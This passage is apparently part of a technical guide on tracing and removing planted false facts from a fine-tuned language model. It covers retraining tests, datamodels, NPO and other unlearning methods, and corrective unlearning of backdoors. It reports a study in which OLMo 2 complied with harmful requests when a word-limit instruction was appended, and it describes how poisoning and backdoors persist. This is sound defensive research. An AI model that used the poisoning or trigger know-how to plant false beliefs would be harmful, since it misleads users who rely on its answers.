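If retraining without the suspected examples doesn't weaken the false belief, those examples may still have contributed to it, because the planted examples left in the data can be enough to teach it. If the company had found only 50 of the 100 planted pairs, five runs without those 50 might still average 51%.

The easiest next step is for the company to widen the removal to all 500 halogen pairs, true and false, and retrain. The resulting model would be a poor product but a useful test. If it scores close to the base model's 74%, the damage comes from somewhere in those pairs. If it still scores 50%, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the pairs about atomic size.

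The company can then reverse the test by adding the 50 suspects to the 9,500 pairs on other subjects and retraining. If 30 planted pairs are enough to cause the damage, as in the earlier example, these 50 will bring it back, even though removing them changed nothing. As a control, the company adds 50 true halogen pairs instead. This test shows that the suspects can cause the damage, but it somewhat exaggerates how much they contributed to it in the original model, because the honest halogen pairs that would have counteracted them are missing.

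Rosser and Lee used the same approach for refusals of harmful requests. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems did not refuse more often than before. When they added the documents their methods had linked to refusal, the model refused more often.

### Searching without a list of suspects

Retraining can also be used to search for an unknown cluster. The obvious way is to halve the data, train on each half, keep the half that produces the damage, and repeat. If a single pair were responsible, isolating it among 10,000 would take 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. At two runs per round, that is 28 runs, or 84 with three seeds.

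Repeated splitting fails when the cluster is redundant. A random split puts about 50 planted pairs in each half, and with a threshold of 30, both halves produce a damaged model. Splitting again puts about 25 in each quarter, which is too few to damage any of the models. The company learns nothing from either round about where the planted pairs are.

Halving works better when the whole cluster falls within one group. If all the planted pairs came from one of 16 suppliers, the company could find that supplier in four rounds. If several suppliers may be involved, it is simpler to train 16 models, each on one supplier's data added to a set the company trusts. If a supplier's data contains enough planted pairs, it will damage the model trained on it, regardless of what the other suppliers contributed.

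A more general method trains on many random subsets and works out statistically which pairs go with the damage. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a linear formula to the results:

predicted output = θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is 1 if the subset contains example j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight θⱼ estimates how much example j changes the output for a typical subset. The fit penalises large weights, which sets most of them to zero and leaves the few examples that matter. For the output, Ilyas and colleagues avoid a simple right or wrong and record the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the strongest wrong one, which also reveals changes too small to flip the answer. One pool of trained models serves for any number of test questions.

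This method is hard to use because it requires so many training runs. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. This was feasible only because a network took 17 seconds to train on half the data. The predicted outputs had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual outputs. *DsDm* (2024) describes this regression as the optimal way to estimate such weights, but says it takes a lot of compute because each data point in the regression requires a training run.

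Fewer retraining runs are needed if only a few examples matter. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that when k of N examples have an effect, the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to k log N. For 100 planted pairs among 10,000, k log N is about 920, but the proof does not give the constant that multiplies it.

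Lin and colleagues vary the size of the subsets from run to run because they cannot know beforehand which sizes will change the prediction. In their poisoned version of CIFAR-10, dropping up to half of the data at random did not affect the wrong prediction. All the change happened when subsets held between 10% and 50% of the data.

The halogen example shows the same thing in numbers. With a threshold of 30, a given planted pair decides the answer only when the subset contains exactly 29 of the other 99. If each pair has a 50% chance of inclusion, that happens less than once in 50,000 runs. With a 30% chance, it happens in 8.7% of them, so the wrong answer is 8.7 points more common in subsets that contain the pair. Over M runs, the standard error of that comparison is about

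0.5 × √(1/(0.3M) + 1/(0.7M)) ≈ 1.09/√M

To catch 90% of the planted pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones, the company would need about 1,350 runs. The hypothetical fact-checker in the earlier example did equally well without any training runs, so random subsets are worth using on pairs only when nobody can check the facts. They are more attractive for testing suppliers, since there are far fewer suppliers than pairs. Lin and colleagues extend their method to such groups, and to groups within groups, and add a way to limit the share of accusations that are false.

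### What retraining costs

Removing a suspected cluster and retraining would be impractical if the planted facts were in the pre-training data. Suppose the company's 10,000 pairs average 200 tokens each and it trains on them three times, for 6 million tokens in all. The pre-training runs in the medical poisoning study each used 104.7 billion tokens, so for a model of the same size, one such run would take about 17,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning. Those runs were small by industry standards.

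If one fine-tuning run takes 20 minutes on a single graphics card, the protocol's 20 runs take under seven hours. The runs for the 1,350 random subsets would take almost 19 days on one card, or a little over two days on eight. Larger fine-tuning sets take longer. Rosser and Lee report that retraining accounted for most of the cost and duration of their project, although they trained only a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples.

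### Behaviours that filtering left in place

Three studies from 2026 removed suspected examples from a language model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model. None of them planted false facts, so their results apply only partly here.

Rosser and Lee took a version of OLMo 3 7B, an openly documented model, from before its conversation training and fine-tuned it on a 1% sample of its developers' dataset. They picked seven behaviours that seemed to result, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked all the examples by their likely contribution to each behaviour, using EK-FAC, a probe, changes in activations and a language model as judge. Then they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

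For every behaviour except refusal, targeted removal did little or no better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use that pairing less often. Removing the bold markers from the training text did not reduce the model's use of bold type either.

Their preferred explanation is that the model had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of how an assistant talks, and that fine-tuning on any conversation data made it show them. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them too. In the comments, one reader objected that the title is misleading, and an author agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pre-training data. Another reader reported that, in a quick replication, removing bold markers from the right documents did help.

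The random baseline is the most useful part of this study for an investigator, because without it a modest fall after removing a quarter of the data would have looked like success. The negative result probably doesn't apply to planted facts. The base model scored 74% on halogens, so fine-tuning did not merely bring out errors that were already there. In this respect a planted fact is more like refusal, which the model did not learn from coding problems and which filtering reduced.

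A second experiment by Rosser and Lee supports this. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Chosen by | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Chance | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
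| Changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Removing the bad examples worked when a distinct set of them had caused the behaviour. The method that read the text selected examples best, which is encouraging for a company that can have a chemist read its halogen pairs. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method, but the retrained model gave twice as many misaligned replies. Counting the planted examples a method finds therefore can't replace retraining. Half of this dataset was bad, though, so we can infer little from the experiment about a cluster that makes up 1%.

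### Mislabelled preference pairs in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines a fault that nobody had planted. In one stage of its training, OLMo 2 7B learned to prefer an accepted response to each prompt over a rejected one. Afterwards it sometimes complied with harmful requests if a harmless formatting instruction followed. In an example from Goodfire's web version of the study, the model always refused to write false information about a competitor when the request had no such instruction, but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words".

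The researchers averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing over 150 such prompts to get a direction. They then ranked all 378,341 training examples by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected responses matched that direction. Many of the top examples had reversed labels, with compliance accepted and refusal rejected. The researchers either removed the top examples or swapped their labels, retrained the model, and measured its rate of harmful responses on 120 prompts. The rate for the model trained on the original data was 7.6%.

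| Examples changed | 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed at random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Removed by probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Removed by LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Swapped at random | 7.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Swapped by probe | 6.4% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

Compared with the original model, removing 30,000 examples chosen by the probe cut harmful responses by 62%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. Compared with the random controls, the reductions are 57% and 67%. The two figures differ more for swapping because swapping 30,000 random labels reduced harmful responses by a third.

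The published confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. They are at most about half a percentage point either way, while results for the three random removals range from 6.7% to 8.2%. Differences of one point between methods may therefore be due to chance. The fall from 7.6% to 2.9% is too large to be chance, but repeat runs would be needed to interpret the LESS result, where removing 30,000 examples helped less than removing 12,000.

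Twenty language models had written the responses in the training data, so Xiao and Aranguri could also test removal by source. Removing all responses from the four models that their best method picked reduced the retrained model's rate of harmful responses to 1.2%, the lowest figure in the study. They compared this only with training on the original data, not with removing four models at random. Each ranking method picked a different set of four, and removing any of these sets cut harmful responses by more than half, so removing any four sources might have helped somewhat.

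This study is closer to planted facts than Rosser and Lee's main experiment, because the mislabelled examples pushed the model in one direction, as a cluster of honest errors would. It also shows that removal can work even when the investigator finds the examples only approximately. But OLMo 2's developers could remove 30,000 examples, 8% of the total, without measurably lowering the model's scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following. The chemistry company could not remove the same share, because 8% of its data is 800 pairs, more than it has on halogens altogether.

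### Deleting or correcting

An investigator who has found a false pair can delete it or replace its answer with the true one. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares these two kinds of change on the same examples. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and used EK-FAC to choose the 1,600 that seemed to most encourage the models to decline unanswerable questions and the 1,600 that seemed to most discourage it. They then retrained with the chosen examples deleted, counted twice, or given new answers, and made the same changes to random examples.

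Deleting the chosen examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 didn't help. Replacing their answers had a clear effect, which grew with the number of examples. The original fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. The figure was 50% after the researchers rewrote random examples as refusals to answer, and 60% or 63% after they rewrote examples chosen by influence, depending on which end of the ranking they used.

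A test on harmful requests gave a similar contrast. On one benchmark, OLMo 2 7B had a safety score of 84.1%. Deleting either the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal or those that supposedly discouraged it lowered the score to 82.5%. Replacing the answers with agreement to comply lowered it to 42% for the first group and 58% for the second, compared with 63% for random examples.

The failure of deletion is a reason not to remove pairs because of their influence scores alone. It is weaker evidence against deleting pairs that a chemist has found to be false. Many kinds of examples affect how readily a model declines to answer, so deleting 2.5% of the data leaves plenty of others with the same effect. The false claims about halogens have few sources outside the cluster, so deleting it is more likely to work.

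Rewriting planted pairs with the correct answer should still work better than removing them, because a fully trained model gives the false answer in proportion to that answer's share of the pairs on a question. Suppose a question has ten planted pairs and five honest ones, and the company has found five of the planted pairs. Removing those five would leave the false answer in half of the remaining pairs, while rewriting them would leave it in a third.

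| Action on the five pairs found | Planted | Correct | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Delete | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 33% |

If there were no honest pairs on the question, deleting half of the planted ones would leave the probability of the false answer at 100%, while correcting that half would halve it. Correction can therefore repair damage even when the company has found only part of the cluster. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar difference when causing errors instead of repairing them. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make the prediction wrong by removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images or by mislabelling 35.

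Correcting the suspect pairs is a poor test of whether they caused the errors, because a hundred new correct answers about halogens could raise the score even if the original pairs had done no harm. The company can check by keeping the suspect pairs, adding the same 100 correct answers to the original dataset, and retraining. If that restores the score just as well, the improvement came from the extra correct examples. Deletion adds no new information, so a recovery after deletion is easier to interpret. It makes sense to delete the suspect pairs to establish the cause, then correct them for the model the company will use.

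Correcting the wrong pairs can harm the model's other abilities, a problem that deleting them mostly avoids. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped 30,000 labels, the score on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to between 68% and 69%, regardless of how they chose the examples, presumably because many of the swapped labels had been right. The company should replace only answers that a chemist has confirmed to be false. For a disputed value such as the boiling point of astatine, it can only delete the pair.

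## Removing a cluster's effect without retraining

The chemistry company can retrain its assistant in 20 minutes, so it has little need for another method. Other investigators may be unable to retrain because the planted facts are in the pre-training data or in an early stage of fine-tuning that later stages build on, or because the developer has lost the training code. Unlearning adjusts the finished model instead, and the compute it needs depends mainly on the number of suspect examples rather than the size of the whole dataset.

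### What counts as success

The standard is the model that the developer would have got by retraining without the suspects. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual formal definition. Training involves random choices, so both retraining and unlearning produce a range of possible models. Unlearning succeeds if, for every set R of models,

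Pr[retrained ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[unlearned ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell the two procedures apart. Checking this directly would require many of the retraining runs that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so researchers compare accuracies instead.

Forgetting the false answer is therefore not enough. If the assistant stops calling iodine the most electronegative halogen but names chlorine instead, it is still wrong, whereas a model retrained without the planted data would answer fluorine.

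Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. They call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, including the part that comes from examples nobody has identified. The two goals are the same when the investigator has found every planted pair. If the company has found only 50 of the 100 planted pairs, the assistant would still give wrong answers even after perfect untraining.

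### Three loss functions

Rezaei and colleagues' *RESTOR* study compared three methods for repairing the models it had damaged with false facts about 50 people. Let p_θ be the probabilities of the model under repair, p_c those of the corrupted model, and x₁ to x_T the tokens of a planted text. Each method minimises one of these losses:

- Gradient ascent: (1/T) Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)
- KL divergence: −(1/T) Σᵢ KL(p_θ ‖ p_c), comparing the two next-token distributions at each position
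- Negative preference optimisation (NPO): (2/βT) Σᵢ log(1 + (p_θ(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) / p_c(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎))^β)

Each training objective also included λ times the ordinary training loss on a retain set, which is text that helps the model keep its other abilities. The retain set was general web text with no information about the 50 people.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Each step lowers the false answer's score and raises every other answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest remaining answer gains most. Suppose the corrupted assistant gives iodine 90%, fluorine 6% and chlorine 3%. Pushing iodine down puts fluorine first, but only because fluorine started ahead of chlorine. The push on the false answer's score also grows as its probability falls, so gradient ascent keeps changing weights that the model needs for other questions.

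The KL method increases the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the corrupted model's. This divergence is largest when the model gives high probability to tokens that the corrupted model gave very low probability. The false answer becomes less likely, but the probability it loses could go to any of thousands of tokens besides the true answer. Where the corrupted model's answer was correct, the method moves the model away from that answer too.

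NPO treats the planted text as a rejected response without supplying a preferred one. It pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push on each token by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p_θ / p_c

At the start, r and w are both 1. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 when the false answer's probability is a tenth of what it was in the corrupted model, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth. NPO therefore nearly stops changing the model once the false answer is very unlikely, which gives the true answer a better chance of replacing it.

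### How much knowledge came back

The clean Llama-3 8B model had answered 65.84% of the questions correctly. The table shows accuracy after corruption and after each repair.

| Unrelated true facts per passage | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46% | 49.32% | 62.10% | 63.12% |
| 10 | 49.35% | 32.73% | 41.80% | 62.80% |
| 20 | 45.72% | 35.29% | 41.95% | 63.41% |
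| 25 | 44.45% | 38.03% | 44.65% | 63.91% |

In the last row, NPO regained 91% of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent made every model worse, and KL rarely helped.

For the models corrupted with 20 unrelated facts per passage, Rezaei and colleagues also tracked the questions that the clean model answered correctly but the corrupted model did not.

| Answer after unlearning | NPO | KL | Gradient ascent |
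|---|---|---|---|
| Correct again | 73.40% | 39.23% | 21.28% |
| A different wrong answer | 20.21% | 49.72% | 66.31% |
| The same wrong answer | 6.38% | 11.05% | 12.41% |

Judged only by whether the wrong answer was gone, the three methods scored almost equally, at 94%, 89% and 88%. NPO and gradient ascent both reduced the probability of the corrupted answers, but NPO returned it to the true answers, while gradient ascent spread it over other plausible ones. Gradient ascent also spoiled 32% of the answers that had survived the corruption, compared with under 4% for NPO.

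NPO's overall accuracy slightly overstates its success. Accuracy came within 2.5 points of the clean model's, although more than a quarter of the lost answers stayed wrong. The repaired model must therefore have correctly answered some questions that the clean model missed.

The weaker methods, KL and gradient ascent, did better under other conditions. When the researchers unlearned short passages containing only the false facts, accuracy in the hardest case rose to 58.74% with KL and 48.15% with gradient ascent, and fell slightly to 62.24% with NPO. With a second set of corrupting texts, all three methods helped. But Mistral 7B regained less than half of its lost accuracy with NPO, going from 35.03% to 42.47%, so a good result with NPO on one model does not guarantee a good result on another.

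No method repaired the models trained on passages with swapped names, such as the one that put Jacques Cousteau in *Dreamgirls*. The models scored 30.86% on the five people concerned before the repair attempts and between 28.39% and 32.41% after them. A likely reason is that these passages contain no consistent false answer to suppress. Making the *Dreamgirls* sentence less probable does little to correct the occupation the model gives for Cousteau.

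### Suppressed, not erased

Neither the planted passages nor the retain set contained the true answers, so when the model gave those answers again, they must have come from its weights. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the corruption had not destroyed the original knowledge. Their use of LoRA guaranteed this in one sense, because LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged. Their more useful finding is that adjusting the adapter can restore the true answers without anyone supplying them. Full fine-tuning changes the original matrices, so it may leave less to recover.

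Well-known facts were the easiest to restore. The models usually recovered people's citizenship and languages, which the clean model had known well, but seldom their causes of death or awards. This suggests that fluorine's place as the most electronegative halogen should be easier to restore than a property of a rare halogen compound.

Recovery was easier in the experiment than it would be for the chemistry company, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose each method's settings by testing them on 100 facts with known answers, so the procedure used some correct information. Second, and more importantly, the fine-tuning had taught the models little worth keeping. Deleting the adapter would have restored the clean model exactly, but if the company deleted its own, it would also lose what its assistant had learned from 9,900 honest pairs. *RESTOR* doesn't test whether NPO can remove the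 false facts while preserving that kind of improvement.

Unlearning can also suppress knowledge without erasing it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three language models. Much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge returned when the researchers emphasised keywords in the prompt, without changing the weights. Where unlearning went further, it tended to ruin the model's general performance, which the paper attributes to penalising every token alike. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that many methods train on only one way of expressing a fact, so a question in another form can still elicit it.

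Later training can also undo the repair. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites studies in which a little fine-tuning brought unlearned content back, in one case using harmless data unrelated to that content. These studies mostly concern knowledge that developers wanted to hide. A planted falsehood may be less likely to return, because a restored true answer competes with it, but that remains to be tested. The company should ask its halogen questions in several wordings and repeat them after every later round of fine-tuning.

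### Subtracting the change

An investigator who has the base model can estimate what the planted examples did to the weights and subtract it. This is the approach of Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*. They start from weights θ₀, saved before the model trained on the bad data, and fine-tune them on the bad examples alone to get θ₁. The repaired model is

θ_repaired = θ_finished − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

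where α sets how much to subtract. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ may also contain useful changes, such as a better grasp of how to answer chemistry questions. An optional second term compensates for this by adding β(θ₂ − θ₀), where θ₂ comes from fine-tuning on a sample of good data.

*Revisiting the Past* reports better results than existing methods on *RESTOR*. Checkpoints saved closer to the bad data worked better, but some saved hundreds of billions of tokens earlier still helped. The subtraction assumes that the planted pairs change the weights in roughly the same way alone as when mixed with honest pairs. That is doubtful when honest pairs contradict them, so the company would have to choose α by testing the result on questions with known answers.

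### Poison that unlearning left in place

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining across the different kinds of poisoning. Gradient ascent, for example, reduced the effect of targeted poisoning on the image classifier but not on GPT-2.

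A common way to check unlearning is a membership inference test, which treats an unusually low loss on the removed examples as a sign that the model trained on them. Most of the eight methods did well on such a test even though the poison still affected the model. For planted facts, a high loss on the 100 false pairs is similarly poor evidence of repair, so the company has to measure accuracy on new halogen questions.

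Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean examples do. The second is that they move the weights in a direction perpendicular to the one in which clean examples move them, so training on clean data would never reverse the shift. They tested both ideas only on simple linear models.

The results of Pawelczyk and colleagues conflict less with *RESTOR* than they seem to. Both studies found gradient ascent unreliable on language models, and Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test NPO. Their poisoned text also used a trigger word, whereas *RESTOR* used false facts that contradicted what the model had already learned. An image classifier trained from scratch on poisoned data has no earlier correct answer to return to. *RESTOR* is therefore the better guide for planted facts, though it covers only two models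 and one kind of question.

### When only part of the cluster is known

Corrective unlearning aims to remove the effect of all the bad examples when the investigator has found only some of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured success by accuracy on the affected kind of input and, separately, on all other inputs. They tested image classifiers with 10% to 100% of the bad examples identified.

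With a backdoor planted in 1% of the images, even retraining did not help until the researchers had identified about 80% of the poisoned images. Methods that imitate retraining failed for the same reason. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data, removed the backdoor with only 10% identified, but accuracy on other images fell by about 9 points in one dataset and 3 in another. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) later reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% with SSD to 1.41%.

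SSD failed completely when the researchers swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that a backdoor depends on a few weights that stand out sharply, while confusion between classes is spread over many weights. False halogen facts probably resemble the confusion more, since they change answers to ordinary questions without a trigger. SSD is therefore an unpromising way to remove them.

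Another of their results is easier to apply. On medical scans with only two possible labels, moving the model away from the wrong label worked well even when they had found few of the bad examples, because rejecting one label leaves only the other. If the planted claim is that boiling points fall from fluorine to iodine, pushing the assistant away from "fall" will probably lead it to "rise". But if the planted false answer is "iodine", pushing the assistant away from it leaves several other halogens to choose from.

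Unlearning clean examples by mistake can also harm the model. In the Δ-Influence experiments, Li and colleagues found that SSD and a gradient-ascent method greatly reduced the model's accuracy when the suspect list contained many clean images. Retraining and continued training on the remaining data were robust to such mistakes. A chemist should therefore check the suspect pairs before the company unlearns them.

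### Training on correct facts

Unlearning gives the model only a wrong answer to avoid, while further training on correct pairs also gives it the right one. The difference is large at the start. With iodine at 90% and fluorine at 6%, these are the changes in score per unit of step size:

| One step of | Iodine | Fluorine | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or NPO on "iodine" | −0.10 | +0.06 | 0.16 |
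| Ordinary training on "fluorine" | −0.90 | +0.94 | 1.84 |

The correct pair closes the gap more than ten times as fast. It also works when the true answer is no longer the runner-up.

Its weakness is coverage, since most of the 30 lost points came from questions that no planted pair answers. A hundred corrections might leave many of those errors in place, just as correct fever examples repaired only part of the damage in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Correct pairs on other subjects would probably help even less. When Pawelczyk and colleagues continued training on the clean data after an attack on the whole model, accuracy on images rose from 69.62% to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% from retraining. Continued training usually failed against attacks on a few chosen inputs. Corrected halogen pairs should do better than that, because they answer the same questions as the planted pairs and directly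 contradict them.

Explicit denials, such as "iodine is not the most electronegative halogen", are a riskier form of correction. Slocum and colleagues found that models often absorbed plausible claims from documents that declared them false. A denial likewise puts "iodine" next to the words of the false claim, and it doesn't supply the right answer. A pair that asks whether iodine is the most electronegative halogen and answers "no" mainly teaches the model to answer that yes-or-no question. "Fluorine, not iodine" is a better answer to the open question because it starts with the correct element. No published experiment appears to compare denials with plain corrections as a repair for planted facts.

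The company could combine the two approaches by applying NPO to the planted pairs and using the corrected pairs and the honest pairs as the retain set. This would make the false answers less likely, teach the true ones and help protect the rest of the assistant's chemistry knowledge. A chemist would have to provide the right answers, whereas NPO alone needs little more than a list of false pairs and some test questions.

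### Unlearning as a test of cause

Recovery after unlearning supports the view that the planted claims caused the false answers, but it is weaker evidence than recovery after retraining. Retraining without the suspect pairs changes only the data, while NPO directly trains the model against the false answers, whatever caused them. If somebody had edited the weights to make the assistant answer "iodine", NPO on the suspect pairs might still bring back "fluorine".

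*RESTOR* contains evidence of this. Applying NPO to short passages raised accuracy to 62.24%. The corrupted model had never trained on those passages, but they stated the same false facts as the corrupting texts. The recovery shows that the model had absorbed the false claims and could still produce the true answers, but it doesn't show which texts the model had learned the claims from.

The company can check for this by writing 100 new pairs that make the same false claims in other words and unlearning those from another copy of the assistant. If the score recovers equally well, the first result is not evidence about the suspected pairs in particular. As a second control, the company can train a copy only on the retain set, to see whether extra training on honest pairs explains the improvement.

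A halogen score that doesn't improve is harder to interpret. The suspected texts may not have caused the damage, the list may be incomplete, or the method may not suit this kind of damage. In the name-swapping experiment, all three methods failed even though the researchers knew exactly which texts had caused the damage.

An investigator who can't retrain can still test the unlearning method on errors with a known cause. The company could fine-tune a copy of the assistant on invented falsehoods about the noble gases, then try to unlearn them with the same settings. If that fails, the failure to remove the halogen errors is uninformative. If it succeeds, the halogen failure is some evidence that the suspected documents didn't cause those errors, although falsehoods added at the end of training may be easier to remove than those learned earlier.
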